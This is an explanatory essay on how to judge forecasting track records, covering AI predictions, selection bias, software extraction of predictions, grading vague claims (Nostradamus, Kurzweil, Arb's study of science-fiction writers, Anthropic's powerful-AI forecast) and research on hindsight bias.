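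The best replies to *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* defend informal claims as weak evidence. Rob Bensinger wrote that when someone publicly disagrees with Metaculus and Metaculus then moves towards that person's view, he makes a small update and moves on. He thought most knowledge consists of small updates. He also passed on Elizabeth van Nostrand's argument that precise forecasting suits only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones. Van Nostrand agreed with Jotto999 that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, and that people should not take credit for vague ones.

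Donald Hobson gave a good example of a prediction that a strict standard can leave out. Suppose someone had said in 1970 that future progress would come in computers and not in rockets. They would clearly have been right, but even now it is hard to turn the statement into one objective question. Jotto999 answered that the person could have asked several questions, such as how many people would own computers and how many would have flown in a rocket, or how the cost of computing would fall compared with the cost of lifting cargo into space. This is a good answer for people making predictions today, though he admitted that writing such questions is laborious. It helps less with past predictions, because anyone writing the questions now already knows the answers.

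Yudkowsky had suggested another way to earn trust, telling Christiano that he could begin to build a reputation by saying what he thought was "bold and predictable" about the next five years. Christiano preferred bets, and they eventually bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of them put the chance at 8 per cent and the other at 16. When they made the bet, Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise, and the arithmetic supports this. A medal would favour the higher estimate by 2 to 1, while no medal would favour the lower one by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. It would take many such bets to show which forecaster was better. Christiano also warned that it is easier for others to use a lost bet against someone than for that person to boast about a won one, so careful people have little reason to make many bets.

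Hardly anyone in AI meets all four of Jotto999's requirements. Davidmanheim, in a later review of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, observed that few people even in a community devoted to careful reasoning have a significant forecasting record. Kokotajlo wrote in the 2022 discussion that he did not have much of a record himself. The requirements describe strong evidence well, but anyone who ignores everything weaker will have almost no evidence left. Jotto999 himself accepted that bets carry some information, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much. That depends partly on whether the person collecting the record has looked as hard for failures as for successes.

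### Who ends up in a collection

Jessica Taylor, who writes as jessicata, publishes a yearly collection of AI predictions. When she sees a prediction, she sets an email reminder for its due date so that she can later point out whether it was right, according to *2023 in AI predictions*. This is a good habit because the prediction enters the collection before anyone knows the outcome. But she can only collect what she happens to see. She describes the predictions in *2025 in AI predictions* as a "convenience sample" and says she prefers specific claims about the near future.

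In that edition, Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, although she hedged some of those verdicts. One was partly correct, and another, her own, underestimated AI. She graded only one as simply correct, a prediction by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year.

People who make notable predictions about AI's near future are more likely to believe that it will soon be impressive, so Taylor warns against concluding from their predictions that people who predict AI usually exaggerate. Someone who expects an uneventful year seldom announces it, and few people would repeat the announcement. In the survey that Epoch AI discussed, where everyone answered the same questions, respondents underestimated revenue.

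Due dates add to the imbalance. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and Taylor could grade this at the end of 2025. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was still decades away or longer. If he is right, nobody can confirm it for a long time. Predictions of rapid change come due first, so an early tally will contain too many of them. If change is slow, most of the predictions in that tally will have failed.

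The twelve predictions also came from twelve different people, so they cannot be used to calculate anyone's hit rate. That requires a forecaster who fixes the list of predictions in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It counts 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its publishers both choose and grade the predictions, so one may question how difficult the predictions were and whether the grades are right, but the record includes all the misses.

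### Can software find the predictions?

A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* suggested writing a program to collect and grade every empirical prediction that about a hundred AI commentators had casually made over the past couple of years. This would remove much of the selection bias, because the collector would choose the people first and then take everything they had predicted. But it depends on the software finding the predictions reliably.

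Spicer used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract predictions from Kokotajlo's essay. He split the text into short chunks and ran the model over it twice, the second time showing it the predictions it had already found and asking for more. He reports in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* that the model produced 29 predictions, of which he judged 23 valid, and that he had found 33 himself.

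He doesn't make clear which years these figures cover. He says he evaluated the model only on 2022 and 2023, because its knowledge ended in October 2023. But his table has only 19 predictions for those two years, and the ones he says the model missed come from the part about 2024. The 33 must therefore cover all three years, and the restriction probably applied only to grading. The model also found two valid predictions that Spicer had overlooked, which would bring the total to the 35 in his table. He overlooked one in the note about the chatbot market, even though the note contains the word "predict". The other concerned 2022 but appeared in the part about 2024.

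If those two are among the 23, the model found about two thirds of the known predictions. That share may overstate how well the method works, because Spicer tried several methods on the same text and kept the one that came closest to his own count. The errors also matter more than the total suggests. The model merged separate claims about the size, cost and training time of the largest models, so if one of the three fails, the record may show a single miss instead of two hits and a miss. It also gave 2030 as the date for a claim about Chinese policy that Kokotajlo had placed in 2024, which would have delayed grading by six years. Of the predictions the model left out, the three that Spicer quotes all say that something would work badly or would not happen, for example that AI systems would not cleverly deceive people. Three examples don't establish a pattern, but a collector should check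 whether predictions of this kind are missing, because people easily overlook them too.

Kannan and colleagues ran a much larger test. Three people independently marked the forward-looking claims in 50 company filings, and the researchers kept the 5,066 passages that at least two of them had marked. Ten language models then searched the same filings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most precise, but only 17 per cent of the passages it picked out matched a human-marked claim, and it found 66 per cent of those claims. Gemma 4 31B found 83 per cent of them with a precision of 16 per cent, so a person checking its output would read about six passages for each match.

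These figures probably somewhat understate how well the models did. If a model chose a passage that only one annotator had marked, it counted as an error, and models sometimes divided the text differently from the annotators. Most of the ten models were small or freely downloadable, so stronger ones may do better. Still, casual posts may be no easier to search than company filings, which are formal documents.

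The models also missed some kinds of claim more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 75 per cent of claims about market opportunities but only 40 per cent of claims about a company's organisation and culture. Gaps like these could distort a forecaster's record. If a forecaster got 80 of 100 predictions about technology right and 40 of 100 about society, her true hit rate would be 60 per cent. Software that found 75 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would put it at about 66 per cent, even if every prediction it found was genuine and correctly graded.

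Checking the software's output would not reveal this problem. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 for a narrower task, deciding whether candidate sentences from the news cited prediction-market odds. Two people who had not seen the model's answers checked 303 items, and the first judged 98.7 per cent of the flagged citations to be genuine. The paper notes that this check cannot measure how much the system missed, which it tested separately on a small set of examples assembled by hand. Someone collecting AI predictions can test for missed predictions by reading a few complete essays or interviews, marking every prediction, and counting how many the software found.

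## Grading vague predictions

When a prediction is loosely worded, the grader can be almost entirely free to decide whether it came true. Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century French physician, is an extreme case. He wrote 942 obscure four-line verses, out of order and without dates, according to Alexander's *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama* on Astral Codex Ten. In one of them, a young lion overcomes an older one and pierces his eyes "through a golden cage". In 1559 a count killed King Henry II of France in a joust by driving a lance through his visor, and Nostradamus's admirers took this as a match. They also say that both men had lions on their shields, which is false, and Alexander found no evidence that the helmet was golden.

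Nostradamus benefits from the number of his verses as much as from their obscurity. If each verse independently has a 1 in 200 chance of loosely resembling a given famous event, the chance that none of the 942 resembles it is 0.995⁹⁴², or about 1 per cent, so a determined reader will nearly always find a match. Because no verse has a deadline, the reader also has nearly five centuries of events to choose from.

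Translators have also made Nostradamus's predictions look more accurate. One verse seems to name Louis Pasteur, but "pasteur" is French for "pastor". Another seems to date a London fire to '66, which would fit the Great Fire of 1666. The French is closer to "23 the 6", and commentators think it refers to 23 Protestants whom the authorities burned in groups of six during Nostradamus's lifetime.

Many predictions about AI are too vague to grade well. "AI will soon transform medicine" has no date or threshold, and "transform" could mean anything from automating appointments to curing cancer. Almost anyone who made this prediction could expect to claim a hit eventually, so the hit would be almost no evidence of forecasting skill.

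Vagueness can also make a forecaster look worse than he is. In 1992 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy was the last form of government anyone would need, and that the world would gradually adopt more of it. Alexander gives this prediction about a C-minus so far, but commentators have repeatedly declared it refuted, including after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nobody agreed beforehand how many countries would have to abandon democracy, or for how long, to prove Fukuyama wrong, so each critic can choose a threshold that the latest crisis meets.

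Alexander expects Gary Marcus, the AI sceptic, to have the same trouble. If people predict 50 spectacular advances in AI and only one arrives, Marcus should get credit for doubting the other 49, but everyone will be talking about the one. A grader who works through a written list of the predictions avoids this mistake because the list includes the 49 that didn't happen.

Alexander also shows how to make a vague prediction more specific. If someone predicts that Britain will not commit genocide, critics will apply the word to the Iraq War or the government's handling of COVID. He suggests predicting instead that the British government will not violently kill tens of thousands of its own population. This version covers less, but people who disagree about the meaning of "genocide" can agree on whether it came true.

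### Words that stand in for probabilities

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered in 1951 how differently people understand words for probability. His office had reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, and Kent put the chance at about 65 percent. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

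No attack came, so on the Brier scale a forecast of 20 per cent would have scored 0.04 and a forecast of 80 per cent 0.64. The same sentence could therefore have been a very good forecast or a very bad one. Kent proposed giving such words fixed numerical ranges, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75 per cent, give or take about 12. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, retells the story in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, and argues that forecasters should state numbers.

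Words such as "could" and "may" are harder to grade than "serious possibility", because strictly no outcome refutes them. If a forecaster says AI could cure a disease by 2030 and it does not, the forecaster can still truthfully say that it might have. A grader who reads "could" as 50 per cent may be wrong, because the forecaster might have meant 5. Unless the surrounding text shows what probability the forecaster meant, the claim cannot be scored. It may still be useful as a warning, but the forecaster should not get credit or blame for it.

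### Restating the claim before checking it

Graders usually handle a vague prediction by restating it as a claim that could have failed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel. It describes drivers sitting back while the car follows the road's sensors, so a fair restatement would be "by the end of 2009, members of the public can use at least one long-distance road that guides their cars without their help". That restatement is false, though a generous grader might mark the original claim as true because some countries had motorways with sensors and electronic speed signs by 2009.

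The grader should do this before looking up what happened, with the original wording alongside so that others can judge whether the restatement is fair. When the grader already knows the outcome, as with famous predictions, that knowledge can distort the reading, and somebody else should write the restatement if possible. In full, the procedure is:

1. Add a date and a threshold, using what the forecaster wrote elsewhere in the same text.
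2. Write down what would have made the claim false. If nothing would have, it is not a prediction.
3. If two restatements are equally fair and could lead to opposite verdicts, mark the claim "too vague to grade".
4. Have two people grade the claims separately, and compare their marks before they discuss them.

A grader who admires the forecaster can dismiss misses as "too vague", and a critic can do the same with hits. Graders should therefore assign that label when they restate a prediction and, as with void claims, report how often they use it.

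Comparing two graders is only useful if they are independent. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade predictions that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made in a newspaper article. Human graders at Arb Research, a consultancy, had already marked the same article on a three-point scale. The model and the humans gave the same mark to seven of the ten predictions that appeared on both lists. Two graders choosing among three marks at random would agree about a third of the time. But Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions a few times to bring its marks closer to Arb's, so the agreement reflects how well the model could imitate Arb more than whether Arb was right.

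The three disagreements may be as informative as the seven agreements. Before Spicer's adjustments, the model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's. Spicer had told the model to phrase each prediction as specifically as possible, and Arb's versions were generally vaguer. A more specific claim is easier to get wrong, so some of the difference may have come from how the predictions were restated rather than how they were graded. Two graders should therefore grade the same restatement, and a third person should check whether it is faithful to the original.

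### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

A grader is most likely to be fair if they choose the test before the outcome is known. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company often describes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but that phrase does not specify what a grader should check. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a test in late 2025, well before the deadline. The post considered the forecast very unlikely to come true.

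Redwood first set out what the systems would have to be able to do, drawing on an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Powerful AI should be able to automate all or very nearly all AI research. Given enough context, it should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The systems would not have to replace all these workers at once, since there might not be enough computers to run them.

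"Early 2027" also needed an end date. Redwood Research took it to mean the first third of the year but charitably allowed the first half. The forecast is clearly false if AI systems obviously cannot do any of these three things by the start of July 2027. The rule is generous, because a single success would avoid a clear failure, though it would not show that Anthropic was right. A grader should decide in advance what to call a partial result, and Redwood did not quite do so. It did single out the automation of AI research as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted and the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

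It was harder to work out how confident Anthropic was. Its blog post about its recommendations said "we expect" and attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay, but the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. Anthropic's submission to the government said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A reader might take the blog post's wording to mean a probability above 50 per cent, and the other two to mean perhaps 25 per cent. Redwood assumed about 50 per cent, and noted that one failed prediction at those odds should not change anyone's mind much. The Redwood author's own estimate was about 6 per cent.

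If we take Anthropic's forecast as 50% and Redwood's as 6%, powerful AI arriving by the deadline would favour Anthropic's forecast by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. Its absence would favour Redwood's by 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1. Without the probabilities, a reader would probably treat its absence as proof that Anthropic was wrong and Redwood was right.

Redwood also worked backwards from March 2027 to what Anthropic ought to expect during 2026, if progress was fairly smooth:

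| Date | Speed-up of research engineers at AI companies | Engineering tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | Full, or nearly full, automation | Nearly all |

The author also wrote down in advance how some of these results would change his view. If the June milestones were met, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 per cent to about 15. Writing this down makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later. But the milestones are Redwood's reconstruction of Anthropic's view, so missing them would count against Anthropic only to the extent that the reconstruction is correct. Outsiders also cannot easily measure how much faster engineers work inside an AI company.

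Redwood's forecast is still open in late 2026, so the correct mark is "not yet due". Redwood built its timeline by compressing the events in *AI 2027* into about 60 per cent of the time, which would require progress at roughly 1.7 times the scenario's speed. The AI Futures Project's grading put progress in 2025 at about 0.65 times the scenario's speed, so the forecast began 2026 well behind the pace it needed. That was evidence against the forecast at the start of the year, but a grader who marked it a miss on that basis would be predicting the result before the deadline.

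### Kurzweil's marks and his volunteers' marks

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions for 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and called 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. For a longer list, he has claimed 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86 per cent.

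In *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, describes how he divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and looked for volunteers online to grade them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine took part. They marked each statement they assessed as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that 42 per cent of their marks were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, graded more harshly, with 30 per cent of marks true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

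The two groups of volunteers therefore differed by 12 percentage points, while Kurzweil's score for himself was more than 50 points above the more lenient group's. Ordinary disagreement among graders doesn't seem large enough to explain that gap. Counting near misses as correct doesn't explain it either, because without the 13 "essentially correct" predictions Kurzweil would still have 89 out of 108, or 82 per cent. Most of the dispute is about predictions he considers fully correct.

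Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several other causes, including the way Kurzweil counted. Suppose a book makes ten claims, each with four linked parts, and five of the claims come true in full while the other five fail. Half the claims are true, but someone who counts each part of a success separately and each failure only once would record 20 hits and 5 misses, or 80 per cent. No one showed that Kurzweil had done this, and it could not explain the whole gap. Grouping failures reduces the number of misses but does not add hits, and Kurzweil claimed 102 hits, while 42 per cent of Armstrong's 172 statements is only about 72.

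Much of the remaining disagreement between Kurzweil and the volunteers probably comes from words without thresholds. "X is Y" may mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or has been Y at least once. One reader thought that Kurzweil called things "typical" when they were merely unsurprising, and "common" when they were merely on sale. Kurzweil and the volunteers may also have disagreed about the facts. He may have believed that technologies were more widespread than they were, and the volunteers may not have known about some that existed. The same reader listed these causes and proposed a good test, which was to show the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons for marking a prediction as correct and see how many changed their marks. If few did, ignorance of the facts was not the main problem.

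Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The claim about self-assessment is well supported, but whether he was an acceptable forecaster depends on how often an informed guesser would have been right, which nobody in the discussion could calculate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies.

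Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, using 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent of the marks were true, 12 weakly true, 10 undecided, 15 weakly false and 52 false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false, and most of which concerned convincing virtual reality or three-dimensional telephone calls. They disagreed most about the claim that computing would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. "Everywhere" and "rarely" have no thresholds, so volunteers could reasonably choose opposite ends of the scale.

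The score also depends on how one combines the volunteers' marks. The 12 per cent is the share of all marks that were "true", not the share of predictions. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, also by Armstrong, gives the average mark for each statement. If one rounds those averages to the nearest point on the scale, only 3 of the 105 statements count as true. The share that counts as false also falls, from 52 per cent to about 30, because averaging pulls marks towards the middle. If eight people call a statement true and two call it false, its average is "weakly true", although most of them had no doubts about it. The majority verdict, reported with the size of the majority, would be easier to interpret.

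### Arb's study and the verdict of "fine"

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics had replied that such predictions usually fail. He wanted to know whether people who think seriously about the distant future get anything right. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and hired contractors to help grade the hundreds of predictions it found.

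Arb used the two scales that Spicer later applied to Kokotajlo's essay. For correctness, 0 meant unambiguously wrong, 1 meant ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 meant unambiguously right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the full scale for difficulty:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: the consensus among experts
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
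- 5: prescient, with no trend to go by

The middle mark for correctness covers both ambiguous predictions, where the grader doesn't know whether the prediction came true, and near misses, where the grader knows it was narrowly wrong. Karnofsky left both out when he calculated his percentages. The table shows his figures for predictions at least 30 years ahead, and how they change if every middle mark counts as a miss.

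| Writer | Right | Wrong | Middle mark | Share right, middle left out | Share right, middle as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between. He called the overall record "fine", but admitted that he had no numerical benchmark and that others might judge it differently. His best evidence is the set of predictions that were difficult, concerned only technology and had a definite date. Asimov got five of these right and one wrong, Clarke six right and five wrong, and Heinlein none right and one wrong. These are good results for Asimov, but the whole set has only 18 clear verdicts, and its selection depends on difficulty marks that people can dispute. For example, Clarke predicted instant contact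 with friends anywhere on Earth, and Arb lowered that prediction's mark to 3 after Karnofsky first drafted his article. Karnofsky disagreed and still thought it more impressive than the predictions that stayed at 4.

A larger problem was that most of the predictions had no dates, so Arb generally gave each the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This made grading possible, but it meant that a prediction could be marked wrong for missing a deadline its writer never set. Loose wording affected other grades. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, but Arb marked the prediction wrong, apparently taking him to mean travel for large numbers of people. Arb was more generous to a prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft,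 marking it right apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post.

### Why another grader found so little

Spicer notes that such gradings are contested, and refers readers to Dan Luu, a software engineer who examined a different set of futurists. Luu chose them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people he already believed to be good or bad. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those he could score, he judged 10 per cent of Patrick Dixon's predictions correct, 7 per cent of Kurzweil's and 3 per cent of Michio Kaku's. For Kurzweil, he used the list of predictions that an associate had cited to support the 86 per cent figure, and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 with a few borderline cases included.

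Luu graded predictions as written. He counted near misses as misses and declined to grade statements that could not have turned out false. Arb had given full marks to a passage saying that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", and to a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu would have rejected both, and he was surely right about the questions, since asking a question does not commit the author to an answer.

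Another of Luu's cases shows how much a score can depend on the grader's strictness. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge published nine predictions about the software industry that Luu could grade. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 based on their wording, but said a grader who rewarded him for getting the general direction right would give him 7 or 8.

Differences in strictness do not explain the whole gap. The middle marks in Arb's study move the three writers' scores by only 3 to 10 percentage points, and even Heinlein's lowest figure is nearly three times Dixon's score. Luu accepts that the three writers still do considerably better than his futurists when near misses count as misses. Some of the gap must therefore come from differences between the forecasters and between the predictions graded. Kurzweil predicted sweeping changes on short deadlines, and the list Luu used contains many of those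 predictions. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be less exciting than people hoped. Luu did not regrade Arb's whole set, so nobody knows how much of the rest of the gap comes from easier predictions and how much from more lenient grading.

Karnofsky and Luu also wanted to answer different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and a hit rate of about 40 per cent on non-obvious claims is reasonable evidence that it isn't, even under the less generous count. He had an interest in that answer, since it supported his case about AI, but he published the figures and linked to the data. Luu was looking for reliable methods of prediction. Someone planning around Kurzweil's dates would have done very badly, and the later arrival of some of the technologies would not have helped them much.

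A grader who does not know how readers will use the record should report one score for the exact wording and another for the general direction. Most of the argument in this dispute comes from comparing one grader's generous score with another's strict one. The direction score needs its own written rule, such as "right within twice the predicted time," because a standard as loose as "basically right" lets graders count failed predictions as successes.

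### When a number is nearly right

Predictions with dates and figures are much easier to grade, but graders still have to decide how close is close enough. Kurzweil had expected solar power to reach a tipping point around 2010. One of Armstrong's readers objected to calling this wrong, because solar power matched the price of grid electricity in Spain in 2012. The reader asked how many years late a prediction has to be before it fails. A two-year delay is a smaller error in a forecast made 20 years ahead than in one made three years ahead, so it makes sense to report the delay as a fraction of the original forecast period.

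Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Harris had Claude check, contains a revenue forecast that is hard to grade for another reason. Aschenbrenner estimated when a big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue. He assumed a starting point of $10 billion in early 2025 and applied OpenAI's growth rate, a doubling about every six months. This gave him a date of mid-2026, in what he called a very naive extrapolation. But growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so his assumptions actually imply autumn 2026. Harris's check appeared before either date, so a verdict of "miss" could only have been provisional.

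The wording also doesn't specify whose revenue counts. Aschenbrenner named established companies such as Google and Microsoft, but he extended OpenAI's trend, so it is unclear whether he would be right if OpenAI reached the figure. A grader should decide this before looking at any accounts. The industry's combined revenue does not count under either reading, because the forecast was about one company.

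Suppose the relevant company had reached $50 billion by the deadline. The forecast would then have been too high by a factor of two, but at the growth rate Aschenbrenner assumed, the company would be only six months late. In an industry growing by 10 per cent a year, the same shortfall would mean a delay of more than seven years. Scorecards for fast-growing quantities should therefore give the error both as a ratio and as a delay, with the delay calculated from observed growth rather than the growth the forecaster assumed.

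## Hindsight bias and how to limit it

Graders can agree on a prediction's wording and on how close counts as right, and still misjudge how hard it was to make because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. To judge an old prediction about chatbots, a grader who has used them for years has to imagine how likely they seemed to someone who had never seen a good one. Experiments suggest that people do this poorly even when they try.

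### The experiments of 1975

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to do well. For example, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. The students assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the real one, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

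In one version, with 20 students in each group, the average probabilities were:

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

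Fischhoff acknowledged that some rise might be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation. A British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggests. But the students had to judge from the passage, and some of them thought it pointed to a British victory while others thought it pointed to a Gurkha one, so they cannot all have been right about what it implied.

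In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. On average, they still rated the outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Their task was much like asking in 2026 what informed people expected of AI in 2021, and simply trying to set the outcome aside hardly helped them.

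In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied how people remember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates and said which events they thought had happened. According to Fischhoff's summary, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such mistakes. A track record reconstructed from memory would therefore have left out many of their worst forecasts.

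### How large is the bias?

In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to the subject, Yudkowsky says that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. Reviews of the research suggest a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. If the judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it.

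Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews largely agree. Guilbault and colleagues also found a smaller effect for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. AI forecasts are more like the real events than the almanac questions.

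Even a modest bias matters when the original probability was low. Suppose an informed guesser had a 5 per cent chance of making a correct prediction and a skilled forecaster had a 20 per cent chance. A correct prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of skill. If hindsight doubles the odds a reader gives the guesser, raising the guesser's estimated chance to about 9.5 per cent, but doesn't raise the reader's estimate for the skilled forecaster, the ratio falls to 2.1. Three independent correct predictions should multiply the odds of skill by 64, but this reader would multiply them by only about 9.

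Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) closely repeated it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. But in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference. Combining all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which looks more like a weak effect than none.

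An online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The failures are the study by Seda and colleagues and a 2024 work by Pinto. Both looked at depressive symptoms and describe their main result in almost the same words, so they may well report the same data. In that case, the count is one success and one failure. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it may not shift every reader's estimate by the 10.8 points found in the original experiment.

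### "I said it", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three parts of the bias but say the evidence for separating them is still sparse. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), which Fischhoff and Beyth found after Nixon's trips. It may partly be a by-product of learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people who misremembered their estimates in this way also made better estimates of new things. Keeping a dated copy of the forecast corrects the memory distortion but not the other two parts.

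Inevitability is the belief that events could hardly have gone differently. Roese and Vohs report that this belief grows stronger when people have a good story about the causes. Even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable once someone explains it well. One such story about the rise of chatbots is that companies trained larger models on more text and the models kept improving. Readers who know this story may find it hard to imagine that chatbots could have remained a curiosity.

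Foreseeability, or "I knew it would happen", is a belief about oneself that depends partly on self-esteem. People who were responsible for a bad result tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while people who only watched it happen tend to claim that they knew. Most people who judge AI forecasts only watched AI develop. If they believe they saw chatbots coming, they will not be much impressed by a forecaster who predicted them in writing.

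Forecasters can also misjudge themselves. In an experiment by Bradfield and Wells that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had had an affair. Those who learned they had guessed correctly were more likely to say they had paid close attention and that the evidence had supported their guess. They also rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. A forecaster's explanation of how she got something right may therefore be sincere and still make her method sound better than it was.

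### Why hindsight can help or harm a forecaster

Hindsight can make a real success look obvious. Kokotajlo suggested that readers imagine how his story would have sounded in 2021, but students in Fischhoff's second experiment mostly failed when asked to make the same kind of effort. Hindsight can also make a reasonable doubt look foolish. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who had learned of one outcome gave 11.5 per cent of the other outcomes no chance at all, compared with 8.0 per cent among students who had not learned of any outcome.

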